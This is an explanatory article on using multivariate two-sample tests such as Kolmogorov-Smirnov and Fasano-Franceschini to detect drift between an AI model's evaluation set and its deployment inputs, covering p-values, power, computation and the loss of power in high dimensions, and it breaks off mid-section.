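# Multivariate two-sample tests for drift between an AI evaluation set and deployment inputs

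## Comparing an evaluation set with deployment inputs

An evaluation score describes how an AI model did on one set of inputs. People who use the score to decide whether to release the model or keep using it assume that the inputs it receives in use resemble those in the test. A two-sample test is a statistical way to check this assumption. It tests whether two collections of data differ by more than chance would explain if both came from the same source. Such tests date from the 1930s. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried them as alarms for machine-learning systems, which tend to fail silently because a model still returns an answer when it receives an unfamiliar kind of input.

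Suppose a company's support assistant runs on a language model. Before launch, staff tested the assistant on 1,000 customer prompts and judged 94% of its answers correct. It now receives 50,000 prompts a week. The 1,000 prompts are the evaluation set, and the prompts customers now send are the deployment inputs. If customers have begun to ask about a product released after the staff chose the evaluation set, the assistant's accuracy may no longer be 94%, and nobody has graded the new answers to check.

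### What a match would mean

The evaluation set and the deployment inputs can come from the same distribution even though they contain different prompts. A distribution gives a probability to every kind of input, including every combination of properties such as topic and length. For example, the next prompt might have a 12% chance of concerning a refund and a 3% chance of running past 1,000 characters. A sample is a finite number of draws from a distribution, so its percentages only roughly match these probabilities.

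The evaluation set has distribution F, and the deployment inputs have distribution G. The null hypothesis is that the evaluation set matches deployment, meaning F = G. A difference between F and G is input drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets up the monitoring of clinical models in the same way, with one distribution for the period before deployment and another for the period after.

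The hypothesis that F = G is so strict that it fails if customers start typing in lower case, even if that makes no question harder. For many evaluations it also fails by design. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), developers generally test with prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial, which ordinary users rarely send. The makers of such a set learn nothing new from rejecting F = G. The comparison is worth making when the evaluation set was supposed to represent ordinary use, for instance because staff drew it at random from last spring's traffic.

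Prompts from ordinary use vary over time and between places. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people held with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. One of their measures was MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two sets of texts and falls towards 0 as the sets become less alike. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and only 0.05 between prompts from different places.

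How much such a gap matters depends on what the evaluation is for. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed WildChat conversations through newer OpenAI models and predicted the rates of undesirable behaviour in production to within a factor of about three on average. WildChat contains hardly any long tasks with tools, and for six kinds of behaviour that occur mostly in such agentic work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

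### P-values, false alarms and power

Two samples differ a little even if F = G. A test therefore computes a statistic, a number that grows with the difference between the samples, and compares it with the values that chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if there is no drift (F = G). It is not the probability that F = G. The usual rule is to reject F = G when p is at most 0.05.

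That rule sets the false-alarm rate, the probability of rejecting when the two distributions are the same. According to *fasano.franceschini.test* (Puritz, Ness-Cohn and Braun, 2023), which describes software for a multivariate two-sample test, a p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis holds, the chance that p ≤ α is at most α for every α between 0 and 1. A company that tests at the 5% level should therefore expect, on average, up to one false alarm in twenty comparisons even if its inputs never drift from the evaluation set.

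Power is the probability of rejecting F = G when F and G differ, and it depends on how they differ. Suppose refund questions make up 10% of F, and a standard test of two proportions at the 5% level compares their share in samples of 1,000 prompts from F and G. If the share in G has risen to 15%, the test rejects about 92% of the time. If it has risen only to 12%, the test rejects about 30% of the time. If the share stays the same but customers switch from English to Spanish, the test's power is no higher than its false-alarm rate. A claim that a test has 90% power must therefore specify the difference it would detect. Failure to reject is poor evidence for F = G unless the test has high power against the differences that matter.

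### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

An old evaluation score can become inaccurate even if the inputs don't drift. Dolin and colleagues call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between an input and its right answer does not, as when more customers ask about refunds but the refund policy stays the same. In concept drift, that relation changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, if the company shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14 and the assistant keeps giving the same answers to the same questions, those answers are now wrong. Comparing prompts can't reveal this because their distribution hasn't changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that detecting concept drift requires labelled data, meaning inputs paired with their current right answers.

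The assistant can change too, if the provider replaces its model or the company rewrites its instructions. The score then describes a system that is no longer in use. The customers' prompts won't show this change, at least until customers react to the new behaviour.

Dolin and colleagues also describe label shift, in which some correct answers become more common, as flu diagnoses do in winter. Because flu patients have flu symptoms, label shift usually changes the inputs too, and a test on unlabelled inputs can detect it. Such a test always detects the change in the inputs, whatever caused it.

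### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs one number per input. Prompt length is easy to measure and varies with use. *Search Arena* (2025) reports an average prompt length of 594.9 in WildChat, compared with 57.1 among people trying out models with web search.

For any length x, compute the share of the evaluation set that is no longer than x. As x runs from the shortest prompt to the longest, this share climbs in steps to 1. The resulting staircase is the empirical distribution function of the sample, written F̂. The deployment inputs give a second staircase, Ĝ. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

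D = max over x of |F̂(x) − Ĝ(x)|

D is 0 when the staircases coincide and 1 when every prompt in one sample is shorter than every prompt in the other.

Prompt lengths do not follow a bell curve. In a sample of 20,680 WildChat prompts, *PromptPrint* (2026) reports a mean of 187 characters, a median of 98 and a standard deviation of 312, the pattern of many short prompts and a few enormous ones. The KS test copes with this because it uses only the order of the observations, as Viehmann (2021) explains in a technical report on calculating its p-values. Sort the lengths from both samples into one line, then replace each length by a letter, A for the evaluation set and B for deployment. The string of letters determines D. If F = G and no two lengths are equal, every arrangement of the A's and B's is equally likely, whatever shape F has, so the p-value comes down to counting arrangements. (Character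 counts do produce ties. With ties the usual critical values err towards too few rejections.)

For large samples a formula replaces the counting. Let n₁ and n₂ be the two sample sizes and let M = D × √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)). Smirnov showed that the p-value approaches a series whose first term is 2·exp(−2M²), and Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, note that at the 5% level and below this term is very nearly the whole series. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives M ≈ 1.358. The test therefore rejects at the 5% level when D exceeds approximately

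1.36 × √((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂))

In an example from *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample*, by the US standards agency NIST, the samples have 249 and 79 observations. The formula gives a critical value of 0.1756, the same as NIST's, and the observed D of 0.6003 is far above it.

Suppose the support company draws 1,000 of the week's prompts at random and compares their lengths with those in the evaluation set. The figures are invented.

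| Length at most (characters) | Share of evaluation set | Share of deployment inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 800 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The full calculation measures the gap at every length that occurs. If the gap is widest at 100 characters, D = 0.10. The critical value is 1.36 × √(2,000/1,000,000), or 0.061, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. M is 2.24 and the p-value is about 0.00009. Customers are sending shorter prompts than the staff used.

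If the widest gap had been 0.05, the p-value would have been about 0.16 and the test would not have rejected the null hypothesis. Using all 50,000 of the week's prompts instead of 1,000 lowers the critical value to 0.043, and the same gap of 0.05 then gives a p-value of about 0.015. More traffic would hardly help, because with 1,000 evaluation prompts the critical value cannot fall below 1.36/√1,000, which also rounds to 0.043. The smaller sample, which in practice is nearly always the evaluation set, limits how far the critical value can fall.

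The KS test can also have low power against particular differences. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) gives a case in which its power at the 5% level is 0.045, so the test is slightly less likely to reject with this form of drift than with no drift.

All these probabilities rest on the assumption that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each prompt is drawn independently of the others and all prompts in a sample come from one distribution. Under Wei and Dudley's null hypothesis, all n₁ + n₂ observations are i.i.d. draws from a single distribution F. Dolin and colleagues list eleven two-sample tests for monitoring, including the KS test, and all eleven require the observations within each period to be i.i.d. Real traffic can violate this assumption, and a later section covers the consequences.

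### From one number to thousands

Length captures little of what is in a prompt. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the overall distribution of input lengths stayed broadly stable over a year of traffic, while newer groups of users tended to send longer inputs than earlier groups. A KS test on length alone could easily have missed this change in the users and what they asked for.

To compare what prompts are about, software first has to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. An embedding model does this so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then converts each token into a vector that depends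 on the whole text. The model averages these vectors and applies a linear step to get the desired number of coordinates. Training moves the vectors of a query and a matching passage closer together and pushes those of other passages away. The full embedding has 3,072 coordinates, but the developers also trained it to work when users keep only the first 768 or 1,536. The small model in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) produces 768.

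Such numbers are typical. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) gives the common range as a few hundred to a few thousand coordinates and proves that having too few can make an embedding much less accurate. The proof concerns lists of comparisons of the form "text i is closer to text j than to text k". Some lists can be satisfied completely with enough coordinates, but with only a small fixed fraction of that number, no embedding satisfies much more than half of the comparisons, the share that random placement already achieves. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar limit in search, where the number of coordinates restricts which groups of documents can be the top results for a query.

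The marginal distribution of a coordinate is its distribution taken alone. With 3,072 coordinates, the company could run a KS test on each marginal and still miss drift in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose one coordinate records whether a prompt is short or long, and another records whether it concerns a bill or a technical fault. In both samples, half of the prompts are short and half concern bills. In the evaluation set all billing questions are short and all fault reports are long, while in deployment all billing questions are long and all fault reports are short. Both marginals are identical across the samples, so a test on either coordinate alone cannot detect the drift, even though no deployment input is of a kind that the evaluation set contains. Detecting this change in the dependence between the coordinates requires a test on the joint distribution, and the power of such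 tests tends to fall as the number of coordinates rises.

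## How the Fasano-Franceschini test works

The KS test compares the shares of two samples that lie below a threshold. When two numbers describe each prompt, "below" can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the support company records each prompt's length and how many years its sender has been a customer. Relative to any reference point, it could count either shorter or longer prompts, from either newer or longer-standing customers, which gives four ways to accumulate probability. In d dimensions there are 2^d ways.

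When each input is described by a single number, counting from below or from above gives the same gap between the samples. In the earlier table, 44% of the evaluation set and 54% of the deployment inputs were at most 100 characters long, so 56% and 46% were longer, and the gap is 10 percentage points either way. In two dimensions, the shares in the four quadrants around a point add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth, but one alone doesn't determine the others. The largest gap can therefore differ depending on whether we count from the lower left or the upper left.

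### Peacock's test and the 1987 shortcut

J. A. Peacock's remedy, in *Two-dimensional goodness-of-fit testing in astronomy* (1983), was to compute the gap in all four directions and keep the largest. His test divides the plane into quadrants around each of a set of points, called origins. According to Puritz and colleagues, he used every combination of an observed first coordinate with an observed second coordinate as an origin, even if no observation has both. With n points, this gives n² origins and 4n² quadrants.

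Four years later, G. Fasano and A. Franceschini published *A multidimensional version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. They kept all four directions but used only the observed points as origins, which leaves 4n quadrants. For two samples of 1,000 prompts, this reduces the number of quadrants from 16 million to 8,000. Their paper covered two and three dimensions, but the same method works in any number.

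### The statistic

The evaluation set X has n₁ prompts, and the deployment inputs Y have n₂ prompts. Each prompt is a list of d numbers. An origin divides the space into 2^d orthants, which are quadrants when d is 2. Each orthant corresponds to one choice of "greater" or "less" than the origin for every coordinate. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a point p as the origin. In every orthant around p, find the share of X and the share of Y. The largest absolute difference between the two shares is D(p).
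2. Repeat this with every point of X as the origin. The largest D(p) is D₁.
3. Repeat it with every point of Y as the origin. The largest D(p) is D₂.
4. Average D₁ and D₂ and scale the result by the sample sizes:

T = √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) × (D₁ + D₂)/2

The scaling factor is the same one that turned D into M for the KS test.

T depends only on the order of the points along each coordinate, so replacing every length with its logarithm leaves T unchanged. Rotating the data does change T, because the orthants are aligned with the axes. In *Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, Hagen, Jackson and colleagues (2021) explicitly assume that the given coordinate system suits the data. This assumption is reasonable for length and years as a customer, but harder to justify for an embedding, where similarity between texts depends on the distances between points, which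 rotation preserves.

### An example with eight prompts

In this example with invented figures, the first coordinate is a prompt's length in hundreds of characters, and the second is the number of years its sender has been a customer.

- X: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4)
- Y: (1.5, 4.5), (2.5, 3.5), (3.5, 2.5), (4.5, 1.5)

Longer prompts come from longer-standing customers in the evaluation set but from newer customers in deployment. When the points are sorted by prompt length or by years as a customer, the two samples alternate, so their empirical CDFs differ by at most one step and the KS gap is 0.25 on each coordinate.

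The origin is now (3, 3). Under the definition that Puritz and colleagues use, a point that ties with the origin on any coordinate belongs to no orthant, so the counts exclude the origin itself.

| Quadrant around (3, 3) | Points of X | Points of Y | Share of X | Share of Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, more years | (4, 4) | none | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shorter, more years | none | (1.5, 4.5), (2.5, 3.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
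| Shorter, fewer years | (1, 1), (2, 2) | none | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Longer, fewer years | none | (3.5, 2.5), (4.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The largest gap is 0.5, and the other three points of X each give 0.25, so D₁ = 0.5. The two middle points of Y each give 0.5 and the two end points each give 0.25, so D₂ is also 0.5. T is √(16/8) × 0.5, or about 0.71.

Peacock's test gives a larger gap on the same data. One of its origins is (3.5, 3.5), which combines the length of one deployment prompt with the years of another. Three of the four evaluation prompts lie to the lower left of this point and no deployment prompt does, so the gap is 0.75.

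A gap of 0.5 is twice the gap on either coordinate alone, but with four prompts per sample it is no evidence of drift. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight points X, 56 give a T at least as large, so the exact p-value is 56/70, or 0.8. If the company drew 1,000 prompts per sample from the same two diagonals, the gap would stay near 0.5, but T would rise to about 11, far more than chance would produce. The KS gaps on the separate coordinates would shrink towards 0.

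Implementations differ in how they count the origin itself, so two programs can report slightly different distances for the same data. Press (2005), who co-wrote the textbook *Numerical Recipes*, explained on the book's forum that the original algorithm puts the origin in whichever quadrant makes the largest difference bigger, while the textbook's code assigned it arbitrarily to one quadrant. In the example, the original rule raises D₁ to 0.75 and leaves D₂ at 0.5. The choice changes a quadrant's share by at most one observation, which is 0.25 here but 0.001 with 1,000 prompts.

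### From the statistic to a p-value

Unlike the KS statistic, the Fasano-Franceschini statistic is not distribution-free. Its typical values under F = G depend on the shape of F, particularly on how strongly the coordinates are correlated. If two coordinates always rise together, all the points lie on one rising curve. Only the lower-left and upper-right quadrants around any of them contain points, and the statistic behaves like the KS statistic. If the coordinates are unrelated, points fall in all four quadrants, so the two samples can differ by chance in more of them.

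Fasano and Franceschini simulated samples from various distributions in two and three dimensions and tabulated critical values. *Numerical Recipes* later fitted a formula to the two-dimensional results. Ness-Cohn and Braun reproduce it in their description of an earlier, two-dimensional version of the software by Puritz and colleagues. With only the leading term of the series, it is

p ≈ 2·exp(−2T²/c²), where c = 1 + √(1 − r²) × (0.25 − 0.75/√n)

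Here r is the correlation between the two coordinates and n is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). With 1,000 prompts in each sample, the test rejects at the 5% level when the average of D₁ and D₂ exceeds about 0.074 if the coordinates are uncorrelated. If they are perfectly correlated, the threshold is about 0.061, the same as for the KS test. The formula becomes unreliable when n is below about 20 or p is above about 0.2, and it applies only in two dimensions.

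Puritz and colleagues know of no published result on the exact distribution of the statistic. Their R package, which accepts data of any dimension, uses a permutation test instead. If F = G and the prompts are i.i.d., the labels "evaluation" and "deployment" carry no information. The pooled observations are then exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them. The program pools all N = n₁ + n₂ prompts, shuffles the labels, and recomputes the statistic as if the shuffled labels were the real ones. After B shuffles,

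p = (1 + number of shuffles whose statistic is at least T)/(1 + B)

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the actual labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never 0. With 99 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and with fewer than 19 it is above 0.05.

This p-value keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any F, in any dimension, for continuous, discrete or mixed data. The same holds for any other statistic, so the choice of statistic affects only the power. The package breaks ties in the statistic at random, which matters mainly in high dimensions.

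The package prints n₁n₂(D₁ + D₂), a whole number, instead of T. In one example, Puritz and colleagues compare 40 draws from one bell-shaped distribution with 42 draws from another, whose mean differs by one standard deviation on each of two coordinates. The output is D = 1932 with a p-value of 0.0018. Dividing 1932 by 2 × 40 × 42 gives 0.575, the average of D₁ and D₂.

### What the test costs to compute

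The simplest method, brute force, uses each of the N points in turn as the origin and compares every other point with it on all d coordinates. This takes about d × N² comparisons. Hagen and colleagues give a cost that grows as 2^d × N², which applies to a program that checks every orthant. A program can avoid the factor of 2^d by skipping empty orthants, which have a gap of 0 and so cannot raise the maximum. Each point lies in at most one orthant around a given origin, so at most N orthants are occupied. With 20 coordinates, for example, 2,000 prompts occupy at most 2,000 of the 1,048,576 orthants around each origin. With the 3,072 coordinates of a full Gemini embedding, the number of orthants has 925 digits.

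A range tree can be faster than brute force when there are few dimensions. It sorts the points by one coordinate after another, so that a program can count the points in a box without visiting each one. Puritz and colleagues estimate that computing the whole statistic takes on the order of N(log N)^(d−1) time for a fixed d, but querying every orthant and building the tree both add to the running time. They timed both methods on samples of equal size from normal distributions. Range trees became faster at about 25 points per sample in two dimensions and about 200 in three. In four and five dimensions, brute force was still faster at 4,000 points, and they presume that the same holds in all higher dimensions. Brute force is therefore the better choice for testing more than three coordinates with an evaluation set of ordinary size.

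The time saved over Peacock's test is much larger than the difference between these two methods. Lopes, Hobson and Reid, in *Computationally efficient algorithms for the two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, timed both tests on simulated particle tracks with two coordinates and 8,192 points per sample, on a 2 GHz processor.

| Test | Brute force | Range tree | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
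| Peacock | 153,833 seconds (about 43 hours) | 5,144 seconds | 0.0834 |
| Fasano-Franceschini | 11.7 seconds | 1.11 seconds | 0.0825 |

These times are for one evaluation of the statistic, and a permutation test needs one for every shuffle. But shuffling changes only the labels of the points, not their positions, so a program can record once which points lie in which orthant and then just recount the labels after each shuffle.

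For larger problems, Hagen and colleagues run the comparisons in parallel on a graphics processor. One of their approximations replaces the orthants with spheres centred on d + 1 corners of the data, so the running time grows only in proportion to d + 1 and to N log N. Their statistic differs slightly from the 1987 original because it takes a single maximum over the points of both samples instead of averaging D₁ and D₂.

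### An objection to using sample points as origins

Jacobs and Phillips (2025), in *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, argue that the 1987 shortcut makes the distance unstable. They use a two-dimensional example to prove that adding or removing one observation can change the distance greatly.

Almost all points of both samples lie very close to the rising diagonal. Around such a point, the upper-left and lower-right quadrants are nearly empty, so the test can only compare the shares of each sample below and above a position on the diagonal, as the KS test does. One stretch of the diagonal contains, from bottom to top, a fraction α/2 of sample Q, a fraction α of sample P, and another α/2 of Q. Elsewhere the samples have matching shares. Moving up this stretch, the cumulative share of Q is first larger by α/2, then that of P is larger by α/2, and finally the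 two are equal, so the largest gap is α/2.

A single new point among n can double the gap. If the point lies below and to the right of the diagonal and its upper-left quadrant contains exactly the middle stretch, that quadrant holds a fraction α of P and none of Q, so the gap rises from α/2 to α. Jacobs and Phillips then give this point probability 1/(2n) in the distribution. About 40% of samples of size n contain it, so two analysts who sample the same source can get distances that differ by a factor of two, however large n is. In a version for d dimensions, the part of the gap that depends on a single point is α(d − 1)/d, which approaches α as d grows.

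The doubling applies to a statistic that takes one maximum over all origins. Fasano and Franceschini average D₁ and D₂, and a single extra point can serve as an origin for only one of them. In the planar construction, their average therefore rises by half, from α/2 to 3α/4. That is still a large effect for one observation, but it does not affect the false-alarm rate of a permutation test, which is valid for any statistic. The objection matters most to someone who uses the distance to report how far deployment has drifted, or who compares distances between months.

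Jacobs and Phillips class Peacock's version as stable, but its exact computation takes time of the order of n^d. They recommend a different statistic, dKS, which follows a definition that the statistician Peter Bickel used in 1969. It counts in one direction only and allows the corner z to lie anywhere in the space:

dKS = max over z of |share of X with every coordinate at most z's − share of Y with every coordinate at most z's|

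In the eight-prompt example dKS is 0.75. Reversing the length axis, so that counting starts from the other side, reduces it to 0.5. Peacock took all directions to avoid this dependence. Jacobs and Phillips reply that one direction is enough for a well-behaved distance. dKS is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from January's prompts to March's is at most the sum of the distances from January to February and from February to March. A maximum over sample points does not automatically have this property, because the set of origins changes with the data. (Hagen and colleagues do call their distance a metric, but they say so of a definition that allows every location as an origin, before they restrict it to sample points.)

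dKS also has a guarantee on sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample lies within ε of the distribution it came from if its size is at least of the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

The d comes from the VC dimension of the regions, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. The required sample size therefore grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates. The guarantee is about how accurately a sample estimates the distance, so a drift that hardly changes dKS remains hard to detect.

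Computing dKS gets harder as dimension rises. Sampling error is already on the order of 1/√n, so Jacobs and Phillips compute the distance only to that precision. Their algorithms for two, three and four dimensions have running times of n times a power of log n. In two dimensions, their program took about 0.2 seconds on samples of roughly a million points, compared with 4.2 hours for an exact sweep. In four dimensions the power is 21, and they say the algorithms for three and four dimensions do not look simple to implement. They prove that a near-linear algorithm for more than four dimensions would also solve a well-studied graph problem, finding the heaviest clique, much faster than any known method. An embedding with 768 coordinates has far too many dimensions for these algorithms.

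They also derive a rejection threshold that needs no shuffling. In two dimensions, with n points in each sample, the test rejects at level δ when dKS exceeds √(4·ln(2n)·ln(1/δ)/n). With 1,000 prompts in each sample and a 5% level, the threshold is 0.30, about five times the gap of 0.061 that the KS test requires on a single coordinate.

### Does the shortcut cost power?

Defenders of the Fasano-Franceschini test usually argue that it has about the same power as Peacock's. Puritz and colleagues cite *The two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Lopes, Reid and Hobson, 2007) for this finding. That paper compared the tests on simulated particle tracks from correctly aligned and slightly misaligned detectors at CERN, with 1,024 or 2,048 tracks per sample. In twelve comparisons of aligned with misaligned data, Peacock's distance ranged from 0.083 to 0.150, and the Fasano-Franceschini distance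 was 0.0015 to 0.011 lower.

These results show that the two distances are nearly equal on such data, but they don't measure how often each test rejects. Lopes and colleagues' p-values are also hard to interpret. In eight comparisons between different samples from the same distribution, neither test gave a p-value below 0.90, whereas well-calibrated p-values would spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Their resampling procedure seems to reject far too rarely, so its p-values are of little use for judging power.

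The simulations in the original papers, which Ness-Cohn and Braun summarise, are better evidence. Peacock's test and the 1987 version had the same power when the coordinates were uncorrelated, and the 1987 version had slightly more when the correlation approached 1. Strongly correlated points lie close to a line, as in the construction by Jacobs and Phillips, so this arrangement does not by itself make the shortcut lose power. The instability also requires a rare point in exactly the right place.

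## Why the Fasano-Franceschini test weakens as dimension rises

Each coordinate added to a prompt's description divides every orthant in two, while the number of prompts stays the same. More orthants therefore hold few or no prompts, which leaves the Fasano-Franceschini test little to compare. Statisticians have long noticed this problem in related tests. An annotated bibliography, *Multivariate Goodness of Fit Procedures for Unbinned Data* (2011), notes that the power of tests based on empirical distribution functions "quickly degrades" in several dimensions. Chen and Friedman (2013) write in *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* that two early multivariate versions of the KS test need a sample size that grows exponentially with dimension.

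### How quickly the orthants empty

The following calculation does not come from the papers on the test. It assumes that the coordinates are continuous and independent, and that F = G.

Because the statistic depends only on the order of the points along each coordinate, we can replace each value by U, the share of the distribution that lies below it, which is uniform between 0 and 1. On that coordinate, an origin at U has a share U of the probability below it and 1 − U above it. Because the coordinates are independent, the probability of an orthant is the product of d such shares, and the fullest orthant takes the larger share every time:

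q = max(U₁, 1 − U₁) × max(U₂, 1 − U₂) × … × max(U_d, 1 − U_d)

Each factor is uniform between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4, so the average of q over all origins is (3/4)^d. A few origins near the edge of the data pull this average up. The average logarithm describes a typical origin better. For one factor it is

2 × ∫ ln x dx (from 1/2 to 1) = ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.307

The fullest orthant around a typical point therefore holds about (2/e)^d, or 0.736^d, of the probability. The table shows how many points this is in a sample of 1,000. Because the statistic is a maximum, the table also gives an approximate figure for the most favourable of the 2,000 origins.

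| Dimension | Points of each sample in the fullest orthant, typical origin | Same, most favourable origin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 398 | about 930 |
| 10 | 46 | about 300 |
| 20 | 2 | about 35 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | about 0.02 |

Drift is harder to distinguish from chance when orthants hold fewer points. Suppose G gives an orthant 20% more probability than F does. If the orthant holds 400 of the 1,000 evaluation prompts, it should hold about 480 of the deployment inputs, and the difference of 80 is nearly four times its standard deviation of 22. If it holds 46 evaluation prompts, it should hold about 55 deployment inputs, and chance alone often produces a difference of 9 because the standard deviation is 10. The test uses only the largest difference across orthants, so a small real difference in one is easily lost among chance differences in thousands of others.

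With enough coordinates, no orthant holds more than one point. On any one coordinate, two points lie on the same side of a third point, the origin, unless the origin is between them. Each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle, so the two points are on the same side with probability 2/3. They share an orthant only if this happens on every coordinate, which has probability (2/3)^d. There are about 4 billion ways to choose an origin and two other points from two samples of 1,000. The expected number of these choices that put both points in one orthant is about six with 50 coordinates and about 0.1 with 60.

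At that stage, every occupied orthant contains a single prompt, so every gap is 1/1,000, whichever sample the prompt belongs to. D₁ and D₂ are both 0.001, and T is 0.022. Shuffling the labels doesn't change T, and neither does any drift that leaves the orthants this empty.

Orthants empty more slowly as dimension rises if the coordinates are correlated. Perfectly correlated points occupy only two orthants around each origin in any dimension, and weaker correlation also helps. If d coordinates are normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the orthant in which all of them are above their medians has probability 1/(d + 1). With ten coordinates that is 9%, compared with 0.1% if they are independent.

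Correlation between coordinates does not always help enough, though. Suppose that prompts vary in only two directions and that each of 768 coordinates is a different mixture of the two. The coordinates then define 768 lines through any point in the plane, which divide it into 1,536 wedges. With 1,000 prompts, the average wedge holds fewer than one, although the widest hold several. If the prompts vary in ten directions, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ regions.

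### Ties and the randomised p-value

When many shuffles give the same statistic as the real labels, the p-value depends on how the program counts ties. The ordinary permutation p-value counts every tie against rejection. If all B shuffles tie, the p-value is (1 + B)/(1 + B) = 1 and the test never rejects, so its false-alarm rate is 0 instead of 5% and its power is also 0.

Puritz and colleagues therefore use a randomised version in their package. It draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and counts only that fraction of the ties:

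p′ = (shuffles with a statistic above T)/(1 + B) + U × (1 + shuffles with a statistic equal to T)/(1 + B)

Suppose that 2 of 99 shuffles exceed T and 11 equal it. The ordinary p-value is 14/100, or 0.14. The randomised p-value is 0.02 + 0.12U, which is at most 0.05 when U is at most 0.25, so the test rejects one time in four.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that this p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, however many ties there are, so the false-alarm rate is 5% as intended. They accept the extra randomness because the shuffles are random anyway, but they add that it makes the result less reproducible. More shuffles stabilize the ordinary p-value but don't reduce the effect of U, which stays as large as the share of ties.

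If every shuffle ties, p′ equals U. The test then rejects 5% of the time whether there is no drift or a great deal, so randomising restores the false-alarm rate but not the power to detect drift.

Puritz and colleagues simulated the false-alarm rate for both versions. They drew two samples of 10 from the same multivariate normal distribution with independent coordinates, used 100 shuffles for each test, and ran 100,000 replications. With the ordinary p-value, the false-alarm rate fell sharply as dimension rose, as the calculation above predicts. Twenty points offer 3,420 ways to choose an origin and two other points, and with 20 coordinates only about one of them puts both points in the same orthant. Larger samples raise the dimension at which this happens, but only from about 20 with 20 points to about 55 with 2,000.

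### The power study

Puritz and colleagues also measured the test's power, or how often it detects real differences, and compared it with that of two other tests available in R. The Cramér test compares distances between points in different samples with distances between points in the same sample. DiProPerm trains a linear classifier to separate the samples, projects the points onto the direction that separates them best, and compares the two means along it. Each sample contained 40 points, the significance level was 5%, and every test ran with its default settings. Each power estimate came from 1,000 replications, so its standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

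The study covered four kinds of difference between two samples. In the location alternative the means differed, and in the dispersion alternative the variances differed. The other two alternatives kept all marginals standard normal and changed only the copula, which describes how the coordinates depend on each other, separately from their marginals. In one, both samples had Gaussian copulas, with a correlation between every pair of coordinates of 0 in the first sample and 0.6 in the second. In the other, both had Clayton copulas, in which low values tend to occur together, with a dependence parameter of 1 in the first sample and 8 in the second.

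The researchers first varied the size of each difference in two dimensions, then fixed the difference and added coordinates.

| Alternative | Two dimensions | More dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Location | All three similar, with Cramér and DiProPerm somewhat ahead | Beyond d = 5, Fasano-Franceschini steadily loses power while the other two gain |
| Dispersion | Fasano-Franceschini and Cramér nearly equal | Equal up to d = 5, then Cramér is ahead |
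| Gaussian copula | Fasano-Franceschini ahead of Cramér | Fasano-Franceschini far ahead of Cramér |
| Clayton copula | Fasano-Franceschini ahead of Cramér, but no test has high power | Fasano-Franceschini far ahead of Cramér |

DiProPerm's power never rose above 5% against the dispersion or copula alternatives. Puritz and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the two samples, which leaves no good direction for separating them.

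The dispersion result may reflect a difference in correlation as well as in variance. The paper gives the second sample's covariance matrix as the identity matrix plus 1.5. In R, that expression adds 1.5 to every entry, which raises the variances to 2.5 and gives every pair of coordinates a correlation of 0.6.

### Losing power on an easier problem

The location result is worse for the test than it first looks, because the second sample's mean was 0.4 higher on every coordinate and so each new coordinate added evidence of the shift. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions, is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 per coordinate here. The total is 0.08d, which rose from 0.16 in two dimensions to 0.4 in five.

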